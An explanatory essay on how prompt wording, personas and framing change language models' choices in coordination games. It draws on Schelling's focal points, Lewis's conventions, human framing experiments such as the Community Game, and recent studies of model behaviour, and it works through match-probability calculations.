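# How wording, personas and prompt language change language models' choices in coordination games

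## What would it mean for language models to share a convention?

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies also run them as agents that write code, place orders and move files on the company's behalf. Agents from different companies sometimes interact, and some of these interactions go well only if both agents make compatible choices without communicating first. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of coding software such as Cursor, where agents running on different providers' models work on the same code, and driving, where cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve have to get past one another.

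In a smaller example, a supplier and a retailer arrange for their agents to exchange a stock list overnight. Each agent must set up its end for either CSV or JSON files, and nobody has told either agent which to use. Either format would do, but the transfer works only if both agents pick the same one. The two companies happen to use the same language model, but the supplier's instructions to it are in German and describe it as a careful auditor, while the retailer's are in English and describe it as a cheerful shop assistant.

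If agents like these had a settled habit of choosing JSON, neither company would need to arrange a format. It is an open question whether language models have such habits, and whether the habits hold when different companies give the models different instructions.

### Four games

Game theory describes a situation like this by its players (the two agents), the actions open to each (CSV or JSON) and the payoffs, which are numbers that rank the combinations of actions by how good they are for each player. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. For two players with payoffs u₁ and u₂, the pair (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium if u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every other action a′ of the first player, and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every other action b′ of the second.

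The stock list is a pure matching game. It has the same structure as the restaurant example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), where two friends want to have dinner together but don't care which of two restaurants they go to. One player picks the row, the other picks the column, and the row player's payoff comes first.

| Pure matching | CSV | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| CSV | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
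| JSON | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both-CSV and both-JSON are Nash equilibria, and they are equally good.

In the Stag Hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, each hunter can go after a stag, which takes two people, or catch a hare alone. The equilibrium in which both hunt the stag is better for everybody.

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Hare | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players hunt stag, neither has a reason to switch. The same is true if both hunt hare, because a player who switches to stag alone gets nothing. A player who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p expects 2p from hunting stag and a guaranteed 1 from hunting hare, so stag is the better choice only if p is above one half.

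In the Battle of the Sexes both players still want to match, but they disagree about where. The name comes from an old story about a couple with different tastes in evenings out. Suppose the supplier's systems handle CSV more cheaply and the retailer's handle JSON more cheaply:

| Battle of the Sexes | CSV | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| CSV | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| JSON | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Again there are two equilibria in which the players match. In a third, each side chooses at random, picking its own favourite two times in three. This is fair, but the players match only four times in nine and expect 2/3 each, less than the 1 that the disfavoured side gets by giving way. People who play such a game repeatedly often end up taking turns. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, OpenAI's largest model at the time, could not coordinate with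 a partner that took turns. Agents that meet only once, like the two with the stock list, cannot take turns.

The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to a different family.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its four payoffs. A player gets the most for defecting alone (3 in the table), less for mutual cooperation (2), less still for mutual defection (1), and the least for cooperating alone (0). A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

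Pure matching, the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes are coordination games because each has several stable outcomes and the players gain by ending up at the same one. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a social dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. A one-off Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so if a new wording switches a model from defecting to cooperating, that may be an important finding about the model, but it isn't a failure to coordinate.

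### Why the payoffs cannot settle it

Unlike in the Stag Hunt, the payoffs in pure matching give no hint about which option to choose. Swapping the names CSV and JSON in the first table leaves the table unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for choosing CSV is an equally good argument for choosing JSON. A rule based only on payoffs must therefore treat the two alike, which means choosing between them at random with equal odds. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that for any number of options, choosing uniformly at random is the only strategy left if neither the names of the options nor the names of the players may count. With n options, two players who choose this way match with probability 1/n, which is 50% for the two file formats and 1% for whole numbers from 1 to 100.

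People do much better because they use the names. The economist Thomas Schelling collected the classic examples in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He asked respondents to name heads or tails, with a prize if their partner named the same side. Schelling (1980) reports that 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two of them picked at random would match about three times in four. When he asked where they would meet a stranger in New York without being able to confer, a majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. He called the sample unscientific and suspected that the station was popular partly because he had asked people in New Haven, Connecticut.

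Heads and Grand Central are focal points, which players choose because they stand out to everyone, not because they pay more. Whether an option stands out depends on the other options. One of Schelling's maps showed many crossroads but only one house. Eleven respondents chose the house and so met each other, while the other four each chose a different crossroads. Players may choose a focal point even when they would rather coordinate on something else. Schelling also ran the coin question as a Battle of the Sexes, in which one player got $3 and the other $2 if both said heads, and the reverse if both said tails. Of the 22 players who stood to get only $2 from heads, 15 still chose it.

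### From focal point to convention

A focal point can settle a single meeting, while a convention is a regular way of choosing that works because each player expects the others to follow it. The philosopher David Lewis gave roughly this account in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as still arguably the received view in philosophy. The usual example is driving on the right. Everyone does it and expects others to do it, and given that expectation, nobody wants to be the exception. Lewis also required that a convention have an alternative that could have done the same job, and driving on the left would have worked just as well.

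Lewis used salience, the quality of standing out, to explain how conventions start. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that noticing that an option stands out gives a player no reason to choose it, because nothing guarantees that the other player will act on the same observation. This is a gap in the theory for people, but it may matter less for language models, since two copies of a program can give the same answer even if neither represents the other.

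Research on artificial agents therefore often uses a less demanding definition. *ConventionPlay* (2026) treats a feature of two agents' joint behaviour as a convention if knowing it is enough for them to coordinate. Its example is a common language, since two agents will coordinate if they both use English or both use French. Under this definition, researchers can measure whether models share a convention without first deciding what the models expect or believe.

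Researchers measure coordination through self-play, which pairs a model with a copy of itself, and cross-play, which pairs agents that were built or set up separately. They can show the results in a grid, with every agent listed along both edges and each pair's average score in the cell where they meet. When each agent is a copy of a single model, the self-play scores run down the diagonal. High scores on the diagonal and low ones elsewhere mean that each agent has a convention and that the conventions differ. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) credits work on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with revealing this problem, as programs that scored well together failed with partners that had trained separately. If two companies give the same model different instructions, the resulting agents share a model but were set up separately, so pairing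 them counts as cross-play.

### How a model comes to an answer

Several things shape what a model writes, and different people control them. The company that develops the model first pretrains it to predict a very large body of text, including books, news, code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that predicting this text well requires modelling the people in it, so a pretrained model can continue a politician's speech or a forum quarrel in character. The developer then trains the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" until the Assistant replies the way the developer wants. Marks et al. argue that this later training mostly refines one of the many characters the model can already produce, but they are unsure how complete this account is.

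The deployer is the next party involved, the company or person who sets up the model for a use. In the stock list case, the supplier and the retailer are separate deployers. The deployer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before any task. These may include a persona, which is an identity, role, trait or attitude that the prompt tells the model to adopt, such as the careful auditor. The deployer also chooses the language and layout of the prompt and, for an agent that runs unattended, the description of the task. Together, these choices make up the configuration. It includes the framing, which is how the prompt describes a game while the players, actions and payoffs stay the same. In a chat product, the user then adds a message, which the deployer doesn't control. Developers also keep some control over these later stages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets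 out a "chain of command" for how a model should rank instructions from different sources.

Finally, a model's answer depends partly on chance. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model that favours JSON will still sometimes answer CSV. A setting called temperature, which the deployer can often adjust, controls how often the software picks less likely options.

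Ballestero and colleagues combine all of this in one definition, in which a player is an algorithm that takes in a message and returns a probability for each action. Two users who run the same deterministic algorithm on the same message will therefore always get the same action. Neither copy has to expect anything of the other, so Gilbert's objection doesn't apply here.

### The hypothesis and the doubt

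The hypothesis is that something close to this holds well beyond exact copies. Developers pretrain their models on much the same text and build them in similar ways, and many products run on the same model with light changes. So the same options should be the natural choices for different agents, and the agents should be able to coordinate without any agreement between their owners. There is decent evidence for this hypothesis. When Ballestero and colleagues asked pairs of players to give matching answers to open questions such as "name a city", copies of one model agreed 72% of the time, pairs of different models 53%, and pairs of people 31%, though both players in each pair of models read the question in the same words.

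Identical copies of a model are guaranteed to coordinate only if they receive identical messages. Deployed agents generally don't, because every deployer changes the text that the model conditions on. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that agents with different models, prompts or roles may face many equally valid actions and succeed only if they converge on one. Schelling described the same problem in people, writing that prominence "depends on time and place and who the people are". In his example, ordinary people lost in a circular area may well head for its centre, but only someone versed in mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular area. A system prompt that tells a model it is a mathematician might change its answer in the same way.

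Hayler and colleagues found two models disagreeing in this way. In their game, one agent, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and has to let her partner Bob know which. She can signal by switching a light on or leaving it off, which doesn't change the payoff, or she can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which reduces the payoff by 5. She can also end the game for a small payoff. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10; Bob can decline to guess for a payoff of 0.5. Nothing in the rules links the light to either animal. If Bob is equally likely to read the signal either way and guesses, signalling is worth 0 on average, while removing the wall is worth a sure 5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer one code, then chose light-on for cat because an action usually goes with the first option. OpenAI's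 GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called light-on for dog the "natural convention" and guessed accordingly. Gemini 3 Pro used its code consistently enough to succeed when paired with itself, so it had a convention, but GPT-5.2 didn't share it.

Those were different models reading descriptions of the same game. Two deployers could produce the same kind of split within a single model by giving it different system prompts. The supplier's careful auditor might lean towards CSV, the format that spreadsheets export, while the retailer's shop assistant stays with JSON. Neither company can see the other's system prompt, so each could test its own agent against itself a thousand times, get a match every time, and still not learn that the transfer would fail.

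## When does a change in choice break coordination?

The supplier and the retailer would learn more from their tests if they shared how often each agent chose each format. They could then use those frequencies to calculate how often the overnight transfer will succeed.

### The match probability

Write p_c(a) for the probability that a model in configuration c chooses action a. Suppose one agent runs in configuration c, another runs in configuration d, and they choose independently. The chance that both choose a is p_c(a) times p_d(a). Adding this up over all the actions gives the match probability:

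M(c, d) = Σₐ p_c(a) p_d(a)

M is the probability that two players make the same choice. Ballestero and colleagues call it the agreement rate, and much of the older literature calls it the coordination index. In a pure matching game where a match pays 1 and a miss pays 0, it is also each player's expected payoff. The self-play score M(c, c) applies when both players use configuration c, and the cross-play score M(c, d) applies when one uses c and the other uses d.

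The two kinds of score are linked. Take the difference between the configurations' probabilities for each action, square it, and add up the squares. This is the squared distance between p_c and p_d, and multiplying it out gives

Σₐ (p_c(a) − p_d(a))² = M(c, c) + M(d, d) − 2M(c, d)

which rearranges to

M(c, d) = ½ [M(c, c) + M(d, d)] − ½ Σₐ (p_c(a) − p_d(a))²

The cross-play score is the average of the two self-play scores, minus a penalty for how much the two configurations' action probabilities differ. The penalty is zero only if these probabilities match for every action.

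Suppose one configuration answers heads to Schelling's coin question 90% of the time and another does so 30% of the time. Two copies of the first match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two copies of the second with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. The first matches the second with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, which is below the 0.5 expected from coin tosses, even though each configuration matches its own copy more often than that. The formula gives the same result, since the average of 0.82 and 0.58 is 0.70, the squared distance is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, and 0.70 − 0.72/2 = 0.34.

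The formula also helps interpret results like those of Ballestero and colleagues, who found that copies of one model agreed 72% of the time and pairs of different models 53%. If both averages weight each model equally, about 28 of the 47 percentage points between 53% and full agreement come from individual models choosing inconsistently. The other 19 come from different models tending to make different choices.

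### Shared shifts and one-sided shifts

Suppose two agents both start at 90% heads, and something in their prompts then changes.

| First agent, heads | Second agent, heads | Match probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.98 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

A new wording that moves both agents from 90% heads to 90% tails changes most of their answers but not how often they match. If it moves both to 99% heads, they match more often. A shared shift reduces matches only if it brings the agents' choices closer to an even split, as in the fourth row, and even there they match more often than they would by choosing at random.

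The fifth row shows what happens when only one agent's choices shift. With two options, each 10-point shift away from heads lowers the match probability by 8 points if the partner chooses heads 90% of the time, and has no effect if the partner chooses heads 50% of the time. Shifting away from the partner's preferred option therefore does the most harm when that preference is strong. A one-sided shift can also help. If an agent goes from 90% to 100% heads while its partner stays at 90%, the match probability rises from 0.82 to 0.90. But a deployer who can't see the other agent's system prompt can't know which direction helps.

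Coordination is worst when two agents have firm but opposed habits, as in the last row. Average choice rates can hide such habits. If a researcher pools a model's answers over many configurations and finds 50% heads, each configuration may answer heads half the time, or half of them may always answer heads and the other half always tails. Randomly paired agents would match half the time in both cases, but in the second, any particular pair would either always match or never match, depending on the two agents' configurations.

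People can have opposed habits too. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* describes experiments by Crawford and colleagues (2008) in which the players wanted to match but each did slightly better from a different option. Payoff differences as small as 2% pushed matching below the rate expected from random choice. With two options and independent choices, that can happen only if the two sides lean in opposite directions.

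### A threshold in the Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt it also matters which option the players match on. Here is a version in which a hare hunter does better alone, because two hare hunters have to share the hares:

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Stag is therefore the better choice only if p is above two thirds. This threshold is higher than the one half in the earlier version of the game because, compared with hunting hare, a player who hunts stag alone now loses 2, while a player who joins a stag hunt gains only 1.

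A small change in the partner's choices can therefore reverse the best reply. Against a partner who hunts stag 70% of the time, stag earns 2.8 on average and hare earns 2.7. If that rate drops to 60%, stag earns 2.4 and hare earns 2.6. In the coin game, heads would remain the best reply if the partner's rate of choosing heads fell from 70% to 60%.

The agent whose behavior stays the same can also lose more than the one that changes. If two agents each hunt stag 90% of the time, each has an expected payoff of 3.53. If one drops to 30%, its expected payoff falls to 3.11, while its partner's falls to 1.31. The partner would do better by also dropping to 30%, which would give each agent an expected payoff of 1.97.

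### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is weaker evidence

Much of the research on framing, in people and in language models, uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs given earlier, defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating, however likely the partner is to cooperate. If a new persona lowers the partner's cooperation rate from 90% to 30%, the other player's expected score drops, but its best reply is still to defect.

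In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between players who care only about their own payoffs, there is no convention for a shift in choice to break. The shift does show that the choice is unstable, because it changed while the players, actions and payoffs stayed the same. Such a model is plausibly unstable in coordination games too, but this needs to be tested. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5% across 25 models, while their scores in coordination games ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. These differences are between models, not between configurations of one model, but they show that a large spread in one kind of game can occur without a large spread in the other.

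There are two exceptions. If the same players meet repeatedly, they can reward and punish each other, which may make mutual cooperation stable. If players care about more than their own payoff, they may not actually be playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, which matters for the experiments on people.

### Is sensitivity to wording a mistake?

*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* points out that in standard game theory, changing the labels on the options does not change the game. But players who ignore the labels can only choose at random. To do better, they have to respond to the labels in the same way. A player whose choice changes with the labels is therefore not necessarily making an error, though standard theory would seem to imply it.

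The economist Michael Bacharach built this into a theory in 1993, called variable frame theory. Bacharach and Stahl (1997), in *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory*, explain it with wine bottles. Two players each pick one bottle from a row and win if they pick the same one. One bottle has the hock shape and all the rest have the claret shape. A player's frame is the set of attributes, such as shape or colour, that the player uses to tell the bottles apart, and the frame determines which options the player has. Somebody who doesn't notice shape can only pick a bottle at random. Somebody who does notice it can also choose the hock bottle, or pick one of the clarets at random. With five bottles, the chances of a match are:

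| | Hock | A random claret | A random bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hock | 1 | 0 | 1/5 |
| A random claret | 0 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| A random bottle | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Both players choosing hock is an equilibrium, and so is both picking a random claret or both picking a random bottle. The theory adds a rule called payoff dominance, which discards any equilibrium that is worse for the players than another one. This leaves only hock, which has a payoff of 1, compared with 1/4 for a random claret and 1/5 for a random bottle.

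If every bottle also has its own colour, this rule isn't enough, because agreeing on the blue bottle would give a payoff of 1, and so would agreeing on the green one. The theory therefore adds another rule, symmetry disqualification. When an attribute sorts the objects into groups of equal size, the players have no reason to favour one group over another, so the rule excludes any solution that does. Colour puts each bottle in a group of its own, so the rule excludes the colour solutions. Shape sorts the bottles into one hock and several clarets, so choosing the hock bottle remains a solution.

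A player may not know which attributes the other has noticed. Suppose there is an even chance that the partner noticed shape and will choose the hock bottle, and otherwise the partner picks at random from the five bottles. Choosing hock then wins with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.6. Picking a random claret wins with probability 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1, because it never matches a partner who chose hock. Hock is the best choice as long as there is any chance that the partner noticed shape. A player who hasn't noticed shape can't take account of the possibility that the partner has.

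Two sensible players can therefore fail to coordinate. Suppose one of the clarets is reddish and all the other bottles are shades of green. A player who notices only shape chooses the hock bottle, and a player who notices only that one bottle is red chooses that one. Each picks the odd one out and would always match a copy of itself, but the two never match each other. If a system prompt changes which attributes a model uses to sort its options, agents given different prompts by two deployers could fail in the same way without either reasoning badly.

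Payoff dominance and symmetry disqualification are demanding assumptions about rationality. Bacharach and Stahl thought the experimental support for them was mixed, although an earlier experiment by Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) had supported the general approach. Bacharach and Stahl's version drops both rules. It starts from a "level-0" player who has no model of the partner and randomly picks a kind of bottle, then a bottle of that kind. With one hock bottle and four clarets, a level-0 player who notices shape picks the hock half the time and each claret one time in eight. Two such players match about 31% of the time, compared with 20% for players who notice nothing. A "level-1" player expects a level-0 partner and strengthens this small bias by always choosing hock, so two level-1 players who notice shape always match.

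In *A Theory of Focal Points*, Sugden (1995) separates the game itself from each player's private description of it, in which a partly random process labels the options. Each player chooses a decision rule that picks a label for every description the player might have. Sugden judges these rules by what would be rational for the players collectively.

Two agents can follow the same rule and still fail to coordinate if their prompts describe the game differently. Suppose both file-transfer agents follow the rule "take the first format listed", but one prompt lists CSV first and the other lists JSON first, so they choose different formats. This kind of instability comes from the labels, so testing whether both agents use the same rule wouldn't catch it.

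The two theories also reflect a disagreement about why focal points work in people. One explanation, as in level-n theory, is that players form beliefs about what others would instinctively pick and respond to those beliefs. The other is team reasoning, in which a player asks what would be best for the two of them to do and then does their part. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, compared the two explanations in two experiments. One strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported the belief-based theory, so people may well do both.

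### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

The best-known experiment on how a game's name affects play is in *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004). In its first study, 48 male American college students played seven rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The experimenters called it the Community Game for some players and the Wall Street Game for others. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name, according to a table in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). Other students had selected the players based on how likely they seemed to cooperate, but these reputations did not predict who cooperated.

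A second study, with 40 Israeli pilot trainees, used the names Kommuna Game and Bursa Game and again found more cooperation under the community name. The trainees expected more cooperation from each other in the Kommuna Game, but their flight instructors, who only predicted the results, expected no such difference. College students who hadn't played also failed to foresee how much the name would matter. Outsiders may therefore be poor judges of whether a change of wording is important.

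These results don't show whether the name makes people want to cooperate more or makes them expect more cooperation from their partner. Ellingsen, Johannesson, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2012), in *Social Framing Effects*, tried to separate these explanations. Expectations can matter in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if some people are conditional cooperators, who are willing to cooperate only if the other person does too.

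In their experiment, two students each received 50 Swedish kronor if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator 5. A player who dislikes coming out ahead might feel each krona of advantage as a loss of 0.6 kronor. Exploiting a cooperator would then be worth 80 − 0.6 × 75 = 35 to that player, less than the 50 from mutual cooperation. If both players feel this way, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt. Each does better by cooperating if the partner cooperates with probability above one half, so a label that raises the expected rate of cooperation from 40% to 60% would lead such a player to switch from defecting to cooperating, with no change in preferences.

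The first experiment had 448 student decision-makers in Stockholm, who played once for real money, with the choices called A and B. When the game was called the Stock Market Game, 26.4% cooperated, compared with 44.9% when it was called the Community Game. In two further groups, a computer chose on behalf of the partner, who didn't know what the game was. The computer cooperated as often as real players had under the same name. In these groups the name made almost no difference, with 26.8% of the students cooperating in the Stock Market Game and 28.7% in the Community Game.

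Perhaps people cooperate in a Community Game because they want to look good to their partner. A second experiment, with 137 decision-makers, tested this by letting the passive partner see the game and the decision. The label still had no effect.

In the third experiment, 272 students played in turn. The second player stated in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, so they didn't have to guess what the first player would do. If the Community label made people want to cooperate, second players should have answered cooperation with cooperation more often in the Community Game. They didn't, and first players' choices didn't differ significantly either. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the names work mainly as coordination devices, by changing what players expect of each other.

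This evidence is good but has gaps. The simple model with the 0.6 loss can't explain the computer result, because a player who cares only about the final split of money should respond the same way to a computer that cooperates as often as a person does. Ellingsen and colleagues prefer a model in which players are generous only towards partners they don't believe to be selfish, and a forced choice doesn't show whether a partner is selfish. But they didn't measure beliefs, and they ran the experiments in different years, with the financial crisis in between. They asked for a single study that directly compares simultaneous and sequential play.

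Later work partly supports them. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz found in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* that describing the choice as giving or as taking changed behaviour and beliefs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It had no effect in the dictator game, where one player divides money with another who has no choice to make. A name's effect evidently has no fixed direction. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), contributions in a repeated game were higher under the Wall Street name, the reverse of the usual result, and the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs.

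*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* presents more mixed evidence. Its literature survey includes several studies that found no significant effect and a few that found small effects in the opposite direction. In its own experiment, with 188 participants in Zurich, the Community name raised contributions over the Wall Street name in a repeated group game but not in a one-shot game. Beliefs and preferences both predicted contributions, and how much each mattered varied with the name. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* argues that players without other cues come up with their own comparisons to real life, and that these probably vary more from person to person. Leaving out the name therefore doesn't give a frame-free baseline, and it could make matching harder.

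The Stockholm figures also show why cooperation rates are a poor substitute for match probabilities. Calling the game the Community Game instead of the Stock Market Game lowered the chance that two randomly paired players make the same choice from 61% to 51%, as calculated from the two cooperation rates. It also raised average earnings from about 31 kronor to about 37.

Both students in each Stockholm pair read the same name, so the shift was shared. If two deployers described the same task differently, the shift would be one-sided. If a Community Game student had met a Stock Market Game student, and each had cooperated at the rates above, the Community student would have expected about 27 kronor and the other about 41. The Community student would have expected more, 31 kronor, if both had read the Stock Market name.

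## How much do the wording and the story around a game change what models choose?

When the experimenters in Stockholm renamed their game, the cooperation rate changed by 18.5 percentage points. Language models can change their choices by much more. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families a survival vote in two wordings. The models chose option B in 4.3% of trials under one wording and in 68.8% under the other.

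### One vote in two wordings

In the first wording, every living human has to choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half of all people choose B. The second wording describes the vote by its possible results. If more than half of people choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives. Both prompts end by asking which option the model would choose if it were a living person, and allow only a one-letter answer. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, each time in a new session with no system prompt.

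The vote is closer to a coordination game than to the conflict between individual and group interests that Wang and Zhang describe. Nobody dies if everyone chooses A or everyone chooses B. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, because switching alone from A to B is fatal and switching alone from B to A gains nothing. People die only if B gets some votes but fewer than half. Since A is always safe for the voter, the only reason to choose B is to help protect others who choose it. A wording that moved everyone from A to B would do no harm, but if it moved only some voters, they could die.

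The families reacted very differently. The table below leaves out answers that named neither letter. Its last three columns give the probability that two answers drawn at random from the same family match.

| Family (models) | B, first wording | B, second wording | Both read first | Both read second | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (3) | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude (14) | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
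| Llama (7) | 0% | 85% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek (3) | 25% | 35% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The Mistral and Claude models each consistently choose one option under the first wording and the other under the second, so two copies of the same model that read different wordings never match. Under the second wording, Claude chose B in all 200 answers that gave a clear choice. Wang and Zhang report 71% because they count the other 80 answers, which gave no clear choice, as not choosing B.

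DeepSeek was the family least sensitive to wording, and its 10-point rise could be due to chance. It was still a poor partner, because its answers were divided under both wordings, so two of its answers match only slightly more often than two coin tosses would.

### Are the two wordings equivalent?

The two wordings lead to the same deaths except in an exact tie, although Wang and Zhang include a table to show that they always do. Under the first wording, people who choose B die only if B gets less than 50%, so they survive a tie. Both rules in the second wording require more than half, so neither covers a tie. In a vote of all living humans, a tie is so unlikely that this gap can hardly explain a shift of 64 points, but it would matter in a small group. With two voters, anyone who chooses B makes up at least half the vote, so B would be completely safe under the first wording, while one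 vote each way would have no defined result under the second.

The change in answers more plausibly comes from the information each text leaves out. The first wording pairs a guarantee for A with a threat for B, and the reader has to work out that enough votes for B save everyone. The second states that outcome but leaves the reader to infer that A is always safe. It also omits the opening line about every living human having to choose. A model that worked through all the consequences should treat the two texts alike. But the texts differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference changed the answers.

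Some evidence suggests that wording affects models less when they reason. In trials with visible reasoning, the share of B answers rose from 0.3% under the first wording to 25.4% under the second. In trials without it, the share rose from 5.4% to 81.1%. Wang and Zhang call this analysis exploratory, and models that show their reasoning may differ from the rest in other ways. The smaller wording effect also didn't mean a safer result, since 25.4% is well short of the half that B needs.

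Another weakness is that Wang and Zhang pool the answers of all the models in a family. They also set the temperature to 0.1, at which a model asked the same question 20 times will mostly repeat itself. The significance tests treat the 1,640 answers to each prompt as independent, but they contain less information than independent answers would. This doesn't change the main result, because the gap is very large and most families show it. Giving each family equal weight yields 4.2% and 68.1%, almost the same as the pooled figures. But the family totals can hide what individual models do. Under the first wording, DeepSeek's models chose B in 15 of 60 answers, which could mean that three models each chose B a quarter of the time or that most of the B answers came from one model.

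Wang and Zhang also suggest that framing matters more when agents can't communicate. They didn't run a version with communication, so their results can't support this.

### When voters read different wordings

Wang and Zhang gave all the models one wording and then gave them all the other, but separate deployers would probably use a mixture of wordings. If a large population of voters answered as the pooled models did, B would get 4.5% of the vote under the first wording (70 of 1,542 answers) and 76.5% under the second (1,128 of 1,474). These figures again leave out answers that named neither letter.

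| Voters who read the second wording | Voters who choose B | Voters who die |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 60% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| 70% | 54.9% | 0% |
| 100% | 76.5% | 0% |

If everyone reads the second wording, B easily gets the 50% it needs and nobody dies. If half the voters read each wording, B gets about 40% and everyone who chose it dies. B becomes safe only once about 63% of voters read the second wording, or 71% if answers without a letter count as not choosing B.

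Below that point, each additional group of voters who read the second wording makes the outcome worse. If most other agents read the first wording, a deployer that switched its own agents to the second would kill most of them. The deployer might still conclude that the second wording is safe if it tested only its own agents and saw a large majority choose B.

The threshold also depends on the model. A population of only Llama models would need about 59% of voters to read the second wording. For Mistral models it would be 50%, and an even split would produce the tie that the second wording has no rule for. DeepSeek models would never reach the threshold, because only 35% of them choose B even if all read the second wording.

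### The same games as stories and as numbers

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested framing on a much larger set of games than the survival vote, which is a single question. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm, into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of one of six two-player games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, the defence ministers of rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. In a coordination game, two hospitals each choose between two data standards, Alpha and Beta, and either will do if both choose the same one.

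Fifteen models played the games against copies of themselves, without communicating. GPT-5.1 wrote each story twice, once from each player's point of view, so the two copies read different texts. Cobben and colleagues measured how often each pair reached the outcome with the highest total payoff and how often it reached a Nash equilibrium.

The original stories describe how good or bad each outcome would be but give no payoff numbers. In a second version, Cobben and colleagues added the numbers. They measured the effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, a game in which each player does best by being aggressive while the other backs down, but both get their worst result if neither backs down. Averaged over 14 models, equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points and the best joint outcome became 10.6 points less common.

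The models in this average reacted differently. The GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B reached the best joint outcome 15 to 30 points less often once they saw the numbers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast reached that outcome more often.

A third version removed the story and left only the payoffs, with the actions labelled A and B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pairs reached the equilibrium, mutual defection, in 91.2% of games on average, compared with about 29% for the same models in the stories. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated with its copy in 98% of the stories, but never when it saw only the payoffs. If one deployer gave Opus the story and another gave it only the payoffs, the first agent would cooperate and the second would defect in almost every game.

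Some of the models that the added numbers had not affected also changed their choices. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's joint cooperation fell from 75% to zero and Llama 3.3 70B's from 84% to 8%. The story itself, not the absence of numbers, had evidently sustained cooperation in these models.

The story and the numbers may not always describe the same game. Many of the stories involve people who aren't players. In one, two psychiatrists running a drug trial decide whether to pressure patients with mild cognitive problems into signing up, but the payoffs cover only the psychiatrists. A model that takes the patients' welfare into account has a good reason to cooperate in the story, but not when the text leaves the patients out. Part of the drop in cooperation may therefore be a sensible response to different information rather than sensitivity to wording.

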